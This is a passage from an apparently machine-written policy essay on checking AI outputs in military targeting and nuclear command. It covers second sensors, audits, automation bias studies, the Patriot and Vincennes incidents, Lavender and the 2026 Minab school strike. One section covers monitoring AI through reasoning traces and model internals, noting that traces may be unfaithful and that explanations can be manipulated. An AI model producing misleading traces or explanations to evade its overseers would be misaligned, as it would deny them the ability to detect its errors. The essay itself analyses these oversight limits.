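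Miscalibrated confidence is worse than none, because it encourages people to act on bad outputs. Balis and O'Neill cite a Defense One report about a US Air Force targeting system that was supposedly right 90 percent of the time, when its real success rate was closer to 25 percent. Using the values above, a strike with a 25 percent chance of being correct would do 7.25 more units of harm than good on average. Testers have also measured calibration only under test conditions, so it may not hold when conditions change.

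Abstention is useful only if the software declines the cases it would have got wrong. Suppose it would misidentify 50 of 1,000 vehicles, and it abstains on 100. If those 100 are no more error-prone than the rest, they contain about five errors and the error rate among the other 900 is still 5 percent. If they contain 30 errors, the rate falls to 2.2 percent. In both cases the staff must identify 100 vehicles another way, and a commander short of time may be tempted to lower the confidence threshold so that the software abstains less often.

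The software can also abstain based on operating conditions rather than its own confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe vehicles that drive themselves only in approved conditions, such as on motorways, and disengage elsewhere. A targeting model could switch off when an ordinary instrument measured too much dust. The enemy might learn to release smoke to trigger the shutdown. The staff would then lose the software's help, but they would know it was off, whereas they would not know if a decoy had fooled the model.

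### What a second system adds

Another way to check an output is to compare it with a different system's output. How much this adds depends almost entirely on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. An early-warning example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the chance of an attack beginning in any given hour is one in 10 million, which works out to about one attack every 1,100 years. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives one false alarm per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years.

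Over 10 billion hours there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. When it gives an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore about 990 in 100,990, or about 1 percent.

If we add a second sensor that performs equally well and whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, both sensors would detect about 980 of the attacks. They would give a false alarm in the same hour only about once in the whole period. If both sound, the chance of an attack is 980 in 981, or about 99.9 percent.

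But suppose the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both use the same processing software. They would then give a false alarm together about 50,000 times, and only 980 of the 50,980 double alarms would be attacks. The second alarm would have raised the chance of an attack from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of an attack when both sound |
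|---|---|
| None, apart from coincidence | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% |
| All | 1% |

Even if the second sensor repeats only one false alarm in 100, the chance of an attack is only about even when both sensors raise an alarm. To be 95 percent confident from experience that the second sensor repeats fewer than one in 100, an armed force would have to observe about 300 false alarms without a repeat, which would take about 3,400 years at one false alarm every 11 years. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude more generally that engineers have no feasible way to validate that two systems fail independently, although they can support modest confidence in independence and look for signs against it.

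Engineers can remove obvious common causes of failure. In nuclear power, according to *GURU* (2026), the main concern about common-cause failure is software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. Two copies of one vision model would make the same mistake about the launcher. A camera and a radar with software from separate teams would share fewer faults, but they might still fail together on a case that was hard for both, such as a decoy with the right shape and a metal skin. Neither would reveal that a factory in the database was really a school.

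Disagreement between the sensors is more robust evidence than agreement. If the first warning sensor sounds and the second is working but silent, the chance of an attack falls from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. If the sensors share half of their false alarms, it still falls to about one in 5,000. A second sensor that may not be independent is therefore much more useful for exposing a false alarm than for confirming a true one. For the same reason, a staff might have an analyst check every vehicle on which two models disagree, without treating those on which they agree as confirmed.

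This works only if the system preserves the disagreement. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to something else to a bicycle, and never established where she was going. A rule that slowed the car whenever the classifications conflicted might have saved her, though it would also have caused many unnecessary stops.

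Waiting for more sensors to agree means deciding on older evidence. Monzon Baeza simulated a port watched by six sources, including radar, cameras, a drone and underwater microphones. The evidence was on average 0.75 seconds old at the moment of decision if any one source could raise the alarm, and 7.10 seconds old if all six had to agree, because the decision then depended on the slowest. The evidence never exceeded the 6.5-second limit for the patrol boat when the rule required four sources or fewer, but it did so 14 percent of the time with five and 62 percent with six. These figures come from a simulation of one imaginary port, but the same reasoning applies to a commander who wants a second satellite to confirm the launcher and has to wait hours for it to pass overhead.

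### Audits and review after action

When the French Army introduced machines for packing parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The Army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute, which helped restore confidence, according to Balis and O'Neill. The possibility of inspection might make a software vendor and the software's supervisors more careful, although it won't affect the software itself.

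Random audits can find a widespread fault without a full review of every output. The Iran campaign averaged 340 targets a day. Reviewing each for two hours would occupy about 28 teams around the clock, but reviewing 30 would need only three. If the software had the hidden fault described earlier, which affected a tenth of the list, the chance that 30 random targets would include at least one affected target is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If the fault affected only one target in 1,000, the chance would be about 3 percent.

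Reviewers have to choose targets at random, because if they pick the suspicious-looking ones they won't learn how often the plausible ones are wrong. They should also examine areas where the software marked nothing, or they will never count the launchers it missed. The audit can give the commander a reason to suspend the software before a fault affects more targets, though it doesn't directly protect any particular target outside the sample. This works best if the auditors finish before the strikes begin.

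Auditors need more than a log of what happened on the screen. Manheim and Homewood point out that an audit of past errors works only if the auditor can identify what went wrong. If the log records that the model proposed a factory and an officer approved it, nobody can find the mistake without separate evidence that the building wasn't a factory. The log should therefore include the image, the model version, the database entry as it stood and the time the officer spent reviewing the proposal, so that auditors can compare these records with later imagery or reports from the ground.

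Near misses are useful too, because they are more common than disasters. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which measure whether a system keeps to less critical limits. For example, a self-driving car may be required to stay a metre away from pedestrians. If it often comes closer, it may have a dirty sensor, even if it has hit nobody. A headquarters could count how often its monitor blocked a target near a protected site. If the daily count rose from two to 20, the database or the model would probably have a fault, and staff could investigate before a strike hit an unlisted protected site.

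### Explanations, reasoning traces and model internals

The remaining option is to examine the reasoning behind the output. As described earlier, language models can give plausible justifications that don't reflect how they reached their answers, so an explanation is more useful if someone can test it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of bank software that refuses a loan but reports that it would have approved one if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A similar explanation for the launcher might be that the model would not have used that label without the long tube on the vehicle's roof. An analyst can look for the tube, and a tester can erase it from the image and run the model again. If the label stays the same, the explanation was wrong. However, Bloomfield and Rushby also cite evidence that people can manipulate such explanations.

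Many language models write out a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve these traces and to require suppliers to provide faithful, readable ones. Traces can expose mistakes. If a trace puts the launcher north of a river but the image shows it to the south, the analyst has a good reason to stop.

A visible mistake in a reasoning trace is much stronger evidence that the output is wrong than a clean trace is that the output is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer finds a flaw in the traces of 40 percent of the wrong outputs and 5 percent of the right ones. A flawed trace then raises the chance of error from 5 percent to about 30 percent, but a clean one lowers it only to about 3 percent. Developers also report that reasoning traces are becoming less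 dependable, as OpenAI did in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A headquarters can reasonably use traces to reject outputs or choose which ones to investigate, but it shouldn't approve a strike because the trace reads well.

Researchers can also look inside the model, and they have linked some groups of artificial neurons, the small computing units that make up a network, to recognisable concepts. If the units that responded to launchers responded just as strongly to empty sand, developers would know the model had learned to recognise the background, and they could retrain it before anyone used it in a forest. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this progress but still some way from the understanding that assurance requires. They also cite more recent work that found significant differences between the concepts of language models and those of people, so a group of units that seems to represent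 "military vehicle" may not match what an officer means by the term.

Better methods may narrow that gap, and inspecting the model could become a valuable way to find hidden faults or tampering. But a commander also needs evidence about the vehicle, because a convincing decoy could activate exactly the same units in the model as a real launcher. Even with a complete account of why the model chose the label, the analyst would still need another image, a different kind of sensor or someone on the ground to find out what was parked beside the warehouse.

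## The case for keeping uncheckable decisions with people

Some critics think that certain decisions should not rest on command software at all, however much an armed force has done to make it safer with testing, monitors and second sources. They object when an error would be very serious, nobody can tell from the output whether it is wrong, and the only safeguard is that a person has to approve it. They don't usually object to software that sorts drone video or plans fuel deliveries.

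### The control problem

The philosopher John Zerilli and three co-authors explained in 2019 why a human supervisor is a weak safeguard. People who supervise a reliable automatic system tend to become complacent, rely on it too much, or hesitate to contradict it. Zerilli and his co-authors called this the control problem and built on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that organisations give decisions to computers because computers can weigh more factors than people can, and do it faster. A supervisor therefore can't check such a decision as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

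Supervisors may also struggle to stay attentive when almost nothing goes wrong, and they lose the skills they would need to take over. But Zerilli and his co-authors concentrate on complacency, which they think is worst when a system is usually right. Operators watch an obviously unreliable system closely. A better system can therefore lead to more mistakes, as some invented figures show:

| Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs that reviewers catch | Wrong outputs acted on |
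|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 | 90% | 2 in 100 |
| 4 in 100 | 25% | 3 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in 1,000 |

The second system makes a fifth as many errors as the first, but more of them get through because the reviewers are less careful. The reviewers catch none of the third system's errors, but this hardly matters.

Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that in high-stakes or safety-critical decisions, a tool should not replace a person unless it is significantly better than people at that particular decision, and close to perfect. An armed force that accepted this would have three options, which it could partly combine:

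- It can wait until a tool meets that standard.
- It can divide a decision into parts and automate only some of them, leaving people with work that holds their attention. Each automated part has to meet the same standard.
- It can use a plainly unreliable tool, provided that people still make the whole judgment themselves and the tool adds something they could not produce. This calls for great caution, because complacency will return as the tool improves.

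Dividing the work is not enough by itself. People seem to become more complacent about automation when they have other tasks, because they attend to those instead of monitoring the automated part.

Designers can sometimes make mistakes less harmful by limiting what the software may decide. Zerilli and his co-authors describe software that New Zealand's public accident insurer designed to approve simple claims but never to refuse one. It passes every doubtful claim to staff, so a software mistake may cost the insurer money but can't deny an injured person cover. Similar military software could remove targets from a strike list but never add them. This approach doesn't work for early warning, where a run-time monitor also has no safe default.

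The standard also combines two requirements, being better than people and being nearly perfect, and a tool can meet the first without meeting the second. Zerilli and his co-authors mention software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75 percent accuracy, against 60 percent for legal experts. Anyone who copied its answers would do better than the experts and still be wrong a quarter of the time. Being better than people is enough when someone has to make a prediction, but a tool must be nearly perfect when the best alternative is to wait, because it can be better than a human guess and still be much worse than waiting. In the test *p* × *C* < *L*, being able to wait safely makes *L* small, so the error rate has to be correspondingly low.

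### Johnson's argument about command judgment

James Johnson, a scholar of military strategy, argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that machines can't take over command judgment. He starts from the OODA loop, a decision cycle devised by the American officer John Boyd. Johnson thinks many readers take Boyd's lesson to be that the faster side wins and neglect the cycle's second step, orientation, in which a commander draws on culture, experience and expectations to make sense of new information. If trucks move toward a border, an officer may see an invasion or an annual exercise, depending on what she knows about the other country.

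According to Johnson, automation works well when the information is good and the judgment is fairly predictable, as in satellite navigation and logistics. In a crisis the information is poor, the enemy reacts, and the situation may have no precedent. He also distinguishes prediction from judgment. Software might estimate that a strike has a 70 percent chance of destroying a launcher and a 5 percent chance of bringing a neighbouring country into the war. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the government is fighting for and what it owes the people it endangers.

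Some of this argument has weakened since Johnson published it in 2022. Language models have become much better at using history and political context, so it is harder to argue that only people can interpret an unfamiliar situation. People also have little data to learn from, since no serving officer has commanded in a nuclear war. Johnson accepts that human decisions in war are far from perfect, and claims only that people have "a sporting chance" of making sound political and ethical judgments.

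His argument about judgment is stronger. A developer could assign values to the launcher and to a wider war, and the software could then recommend a strike without further human input. But the developer would have made the commander's choice months earlier, without knowing what the crisis was about. That would not be a good way to decide, even if the software's predictions were very accurate.

### A legal minimum

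Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but only if Congress was notified. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. The group also wants suppliers to document each system's known failures and unsuitable uses before they win a contract.

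The group's five-second minimum comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers. People with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of it, and their understanding improves until about seven seconds. But a driver looking for nearby cars has an easier task than an officer deciding whether a building is a school. The group set this minimum even though it describes the difference between automatic and manual operation as meaningless when the operator has ten seconds or less, as in one of the Patriot accidents of 2003.

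A five-second minimum would also make almost no difference to software like Maven, where a person already approves each target. The source who reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender was already taking about four times the minimum. If a single officer had paused for five seconds over each of the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, the pauses would have totaled about 83 minutes.

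Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that the delay can't guarantee meaningful oversight. The proposal would be more useful for making human approval the legal default, so that anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify the exception. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon currently decides how much human judgment is appropriate, and it can rewrite the directive on its own.

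### Nuclear weapons and what states have promised

Nuclear launch is the clearest case for keeping a decision with people, because an error could do almost unlimited harm and testing can't establish that the error rate is low enough. A country with submarines hidden at sea can also wait before deciding, so it has good reason not to automate the decision even though a person may be slow or mistaken.

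Many governments endorse some version of this principle. In September 2024, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding pledge to keep human control over actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported. Two months later, after President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, the White House announced that both had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This political statement created no legal obligation, did not define human control, and gave neither country a way to check the other's compliance.

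The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December, appears to be its latest resolution on the subject. It demands that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems used to command them, including those that contain AI. This is broader than the Lima statement, which mentions only the decision to use the weapons. Despite the word "demands", such resolutions are recommendations and don't bind states.

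The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Most nuclear-armed states, then, would not accept this broader wording even in a non-binding text. Their votes are not evidence that they plan to automate a launch, and in 2024 a White House official said that autonomous systems should not get near any such decision. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments have limited.

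India did not vote against the resolution, and its delegate, Manish Tewari, said at the UN on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). This was a statement of policy, which India could change without breaking a treaty. Like the Lima statement, it refers to the decision and leaves room for AI in the preceding analysis.

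On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure that their weapons are under human control. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The treaty binds only its parties, none of which has nuclear weapons, so the call puts political pressure on the nuclear-armed states but does not legally bind them.

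### Bans, delays and manual work

None of these texts explains what an officer should do differently. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states need to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

One such safeguard is a ban on specific uses, such as letting software send a launch order or mark an individual person for attack. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports growing support for a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons, which would prohibit some outright and regulate others. Banning a use works better than banning "AI", because a simple program that launches missiles automatically would be just as dangerous as a neural network that does so. Such a ban is hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't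 easily find out what software runs in a rival's bunker, or whether someone changed it after they left.

Governments can also give people more time to decide. If the target is a building, a commander can schedule the review before the strike. After a nuclear warning, the missile's flight time limits how long leaders can deliberate, unless they have decided in advance not to launch on a warning alone. A leader under pressure could quickly abandon that policy, so some governments also want a physical delay. Lowering alert levels, or de-alerting, might mean storing warheads apart from their missiles, so that a launch takes hours or days to prepare. India has promoted a UN resolution calling for such measures since 1998.

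Suppose false alarms take 15 minutes to resolve on average, and an unresolved one is equally likely to be resolved in any given minute. The chance that a false alarm still looks real is then 51 percent after ten minutes and about one in 3,000 after two hours. A fault that kept producing false evidence would make the alarm last longer, but a launch that took two days to prepare would give people time to find most faults or notice that no missiles had landed.

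De-alerting can be dangerous in a crisis because if two countries start putting their warheads back on missiles, each may fear that the other will finish first and attack. Hidden submarines reduce this danger because neither side has to hurry. A country with a few missiles in known locations has a harder choice, since it could lose its whole arsenal by waiting.

A headquarters that wants to keep decisions with people needs staff who are still able to make them. Its staff could prepare ten randomly chosen targets a day without seeing the software's proposals, then compare their work with the software's. That would keep their skills in use and provide 300 comparisons a month, including some where the staff had noticed something the software missed. While the software was off, the manual team would need to handle only the decisions that could not wait, rather than the software's usual 340 targets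 a day. Commanders could use exercises to find out how many people that takes.

Commanders can also give orders that expire unless someone renews them. A commander might authorise drones to attack launchers in a certain area for six hours. After that, the drones have to stop attacking unless an officer has checked the area again and extended the order. If the officer is distracted, the attacks end, whereas with a human on the loop they would continue until the officer stepped in. An automated nuclear response of the kind Lowther and McGiffin proposed has the opposite default, since it is meant to act when nobody is left to give an order.

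If conditions in an area change at a random moment, an order renewed every six hours will be out of date for three hours on average before anyone reviews it. Hourly renewal reduces that to 30 minutes. But a headquarters with 50 such orders would then have 1,200 renewals a day, or one every 72 seconds, and its officers would probably start approving them without checking them. An enemy could also make the authority expire by jamming the link. Commanders could accept that loss of authority for an attack on launchers but not for a ship's missile defences, which need authority that lasts as long as the threat.

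### If a rival automates

A rival that doesn't wait for human approval may gain an advantage. In a fight between groups of drones, the side that waits could lose its drones before they fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that faster decisions and the ability to operate without communications are real military benefits. But it argues that when communications are jammed, mistakes are also harder to stop because nobody can recall the weapon. An enemy who learns how an automated system behaves can also exploit it.

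The group also quotes Scharre as saying that people can often authorise targets without losing much time, since they don't have to steer the weapon. If software takes one minute to find a launcher and an aircraft takes 20 minutes to reach it, a two-minute human check lengthens the process from 21 minutes to 23. The delay would matter far more if the weapon were already overhead. The case for human approval is therefore strong for most planned strikes but weak for missile defence, which drone combat may increasingly resemble.

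A country would usually be wrong to automate nuclear launch just because a rival has. The rival's automatic launch system would not help it find submarines, so it would not remove the country's ability to retaliate. It would add a risk of accidental war, and a second system would add another. Each system might also react to the other's preparations before people on either side could intervene. A country with secure retaliatory forces should therefore keep the decision with people, even if it suspects that its rival is lying about doing the same. Treaties and inspections matter more for conventional weapons, where automation could bring a military advantage and unilateral restraint might not last.

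### What the launch decision rests on

The other objection is that a human launch decision means little if software supplies everything the person knows. A president with ten minutes, a screen showing 200 incoming missiles and a list of recommended responses may formally decide, but the software has largely determined the choice. Johnson expects the line between machine analysis and human decision to blur in this way. He also doubts that armed forces can contain the problem by limiting AI to low-level tasks, because the results shape what senior leaders believe.

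American nuclear forces already use AI in analysis. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, quotes their commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help its staff interpret large amounts of data. This doesn't mean software controls any weapon, but Daryl Kimball, the association's director, warned that speed could weaken human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them.

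This objection is right about a rule that requires only a final human signature. But a person who can't tell true alarms from false ones may still do some good. A leader who randomly refused half of all launch recommendations would halve the number of accidental wars. The leader would also refuse half of the justified launches, but could still order one later with submarines at sea, whereas no one can take back a launch.

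People can do much better than chance if they have information that did not pass through the software. They recognised the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 partly by using information from outside the system that raised them. A president could speak to an officer reading the raw radar returns, or ask diplomats whether anything in the past week made an attack plausible. Keeping those channels open requires staff, training and communications that don't depend on the main system. Lower alert levels also help, because a leader who can wait for physical evidence of an attack depends much less on anyone's analysis.

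It is easier to keep people in control of response plans than of attack warnings. A president may have minutes to choose a response, but staff prepare the options long before a crisis. They have time to review the targets and assumptions by hand and reject options they can't explain, so the shortage of time during an attack doesn't justify leaving that work to software.

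## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

A reviewer makes a system safer only by catching some of its wrong outputs. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch is *r* in the test for justified dependence. No armed force appears to have published *r* for a targeting staff, so the evidence comes from laboratory experiments on other people and investigations of a few disasters.

### What the experiments measured

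Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system did not flag, despite contrary evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both mistakes among 80 university students using a simple flight simulation. Each student had to track a moving target and respond to gauge readings. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but could fail, and that the gauges were always right.

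When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without an aid. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them.

A targeting staff would make the first mistake if it overlooked a launcher that the software had not marked, and the second if it approved a strike on a tractor that the software had marked as a launcher. If officers caught wrong recommendations at the students' rate, *r* would be 0.35. If the software were wrong about 5 percent of its targets, officers would still approve wrong strikes on 3.25 percent of all its targets.

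The students did well without the aid because the task was easy. No staff could find 97 percent of the launchers in a day's satellite images by hand, so a commander can't conclude from this experiment that the staff would do better without software. The experiment's narrower finding, that people often stopped looking at the right answer when it was in front of them, does apply to a command staff.

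Airline pilots are a better model of a targeting staff than students with little training and nothing at stake, and a related experiment with pilots suggests that training doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a simulator test of 25 professional pilots. The pilots missed about 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to report. Every pilot who received a false message about an engine fire shut the engine down, though no other instrument showed a fire. Afterwards, about two thirds of them remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had never appeared. An investigator who interviews officers after a bad strike should expect some of them to make the same honest mistake about what they checked.

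Pilots in a simulator resemble a missile crew more than a headquarters, where several people look at a target and some of them have hours to do so. Adding reviewers may help less than one would hope. When Skitka and her colleagues tested pairs in 2000, the pairs missed about as many unannounced events as individuals did. If two reviewers each missed 41 percent of such events, as the students did, and missed them independently, both would miss only about 17 percent. In another experiment that year, Skitka's group found that students made fewer mistakes when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for their response times did not have the same benefit, which matters for a headquarters that measures its staff by the number of targets they produce.

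Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied the question in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could receive a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

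The sample is large and the task is close to what military operators do, but the participants were members of the public. They had no training in aircraft recognition, no superior officer waiting for an answer, and no way to ask for another image. The result for knowledgeable people is the most relevant to command, since an armed force can choose and train its operators. It is also the easiest to misapply, because an officer may use software every day without knowing how often it is wrong.

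Studies of officers have mostly asked about attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed students at two American war colleges and reported in 2023 that they did not readily trust weapons enhanced with AI, though some supported adopting them anyway. People's stated trust does not reliably predict what they do when busy. The pilots who shut down the engine would probably have agreed beforehand that a single message was not enough reason to do so. There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which serving officers used command software with planted errors and researchers counted how many they caught. Armed forces may have run such trials in secret.

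### Two kinds of mistake: Patriot and the Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defence batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew. A day or so later, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot that a Patriot radar had locked on to the aircraft, and he fired a missile at the radar, but no one was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

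The software had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly did not work, and the battery had no proper link to its headquarters, where someone might have recognised it. The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the British inquiry, the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the software. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

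The third incident involved less of a decision. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), batteries kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss. When a false missile track appeared on 2 April, a headquarters ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The officer who gave the order expected a person to decide whether to fire, but the crew had left the system in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

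The crews also faced a version of the rare-event problem. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, the screens would have shown about four false missiles and nine real ones, so nearly a third of the apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. Crews trained to trust the label had no reason to expect it to be wrong that often.

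Patriot is the standard example of people trusting a machine too much, but people can also make mistakes when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar data and helps the crew direct weapons, recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending and speeding up toward the ship, and one associated it with a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters.

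The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The crew launched the missiles only about seven minutes after take-off. The Navy's investigators thought that the crew, under stress, had interpreted new information to fit the attack they expected. The equipment was partly to blame, since the display showed the altitude as a number and operators had to work out whether it was rising. But the captain of a nearby frigate had decided that the same aircraft was not a threat.

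A rule telling crews to trust the computer would have helped on the Vincennes but made no difference to the Tornado. For the same reason, a commander needs to know how often reviewers reject right outputs as well as *r*, the rate at which they catch wrong ones. Suppose 20 in 1,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones but also reject 5 percent of the right ones. They will correct ten mistakes and make 49 new ones. This may be worthwhile if rejecting an output only lets a launcher escape. It is much worse if the people who override the system then fire at something it had correctly shown to be harmless.

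More time would probably have helped both crews, since the Tornado's path was about to change and the airliner would have kept climbing. But waiting is also dangerous, as the crew of the Vincennes knew. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had fired two missiles at another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, whose crew did not defend it in time. The attack killed 37 sailors.

### Twenty seconds for each name

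Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 and Local Call in 2024 that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, had at one point marked about 37,000 Palestinians. Early in the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and reportedly found an error rate of 10 percent. The army then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying evidence each time. Those wrongly marked reportedly included police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name.

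If the sample represented the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At the reported 20 seconds each, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A check limited mostly to the person's sex would have caught women marked by mistake but missed almost everyone else wrongly listed, such as a policeman or a militant's brother.

The Israeli military denies this account and says it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions in international law and the army's own rules. Nobody outside the military can verify either account, because the reporting relies on anonymous officers and the military has not published its review records.

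If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender is not a clear case of automation bias. The students and pilots were supposed to check the machine but followed it anyway. The Israeli officers were reportedly doing what their superiors had permitted, and those superiors knew the approximate error rate. More training would have done little to raise *r*, which was low because the superiors had decided to require little checking.

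### The strike on the school in Minab

The Minab strike is the best-documented recent case in which human reviewers approved a wrong target that had passed through AI-enabled software. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the morning of 28 February 2026. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reports that school staff began phoning parents to collect their children when the bombing of Tehran started, and that some pupils were still waiting when the missiles struck.

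The counts of the dead differ. That evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably too low. Iranian state media later reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156 people, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian harm, put the toll at 157 or more in its assessment of 8 October. Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, which made an independent count difficult.

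Besides the wall and the play area, The New York Times (2026) found other signs in satellite images that the old naval building had become a school. The watchtowers near it had disappeared, it had three new public entrances, and its walls had been painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, whose officers used it to create the coordinates for the strike. Iran's navy had never been a priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

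An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a note. The note went into a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Reviewers reportedly looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

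Reports on what the final reviewers saw are hard to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. But the article also describes a commercial image from 2018 that shows painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's activities. The official pictures may have been less sharp or older than reported, or nobody may have looked closely. This matters because automation bias means ignoring contrary evidence, so it would not explain why reviewers missed the school if their pictures showed no sign of it.

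Staff had little time to look for errors. Shortly after negotiations with Iran collapsed, they had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. Aydogan, citing CNN's investigation, reports that analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first. This made sense for launchers that could drive away, but it left fixed sites like the school largely unverified.

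Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes two sources who said that senior commanders set aside the databases' alerts about old records for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Target vetting is optional, so it is also unclear whether anyone requested it for the school. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

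*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon started a programme in 2022 to reduce harm to civilians, partly by mapping where they were before an attack, and ended it in 2025. Central Command's team, the one most likely to ask about civilians, shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of the posts. No one on the team reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine, if not compulsory.

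Officials told Bloomberg that it is unclear whether this review would have caught the mistake. These specialists start by asking where civilians are, so they are more likely to notice a playground in Minab than someone confirming the location of a naval base. But even the full team of ten would have had 100 targets each, or about 22 minutes per target over three 12-hour days.

### Whether Maven contributed

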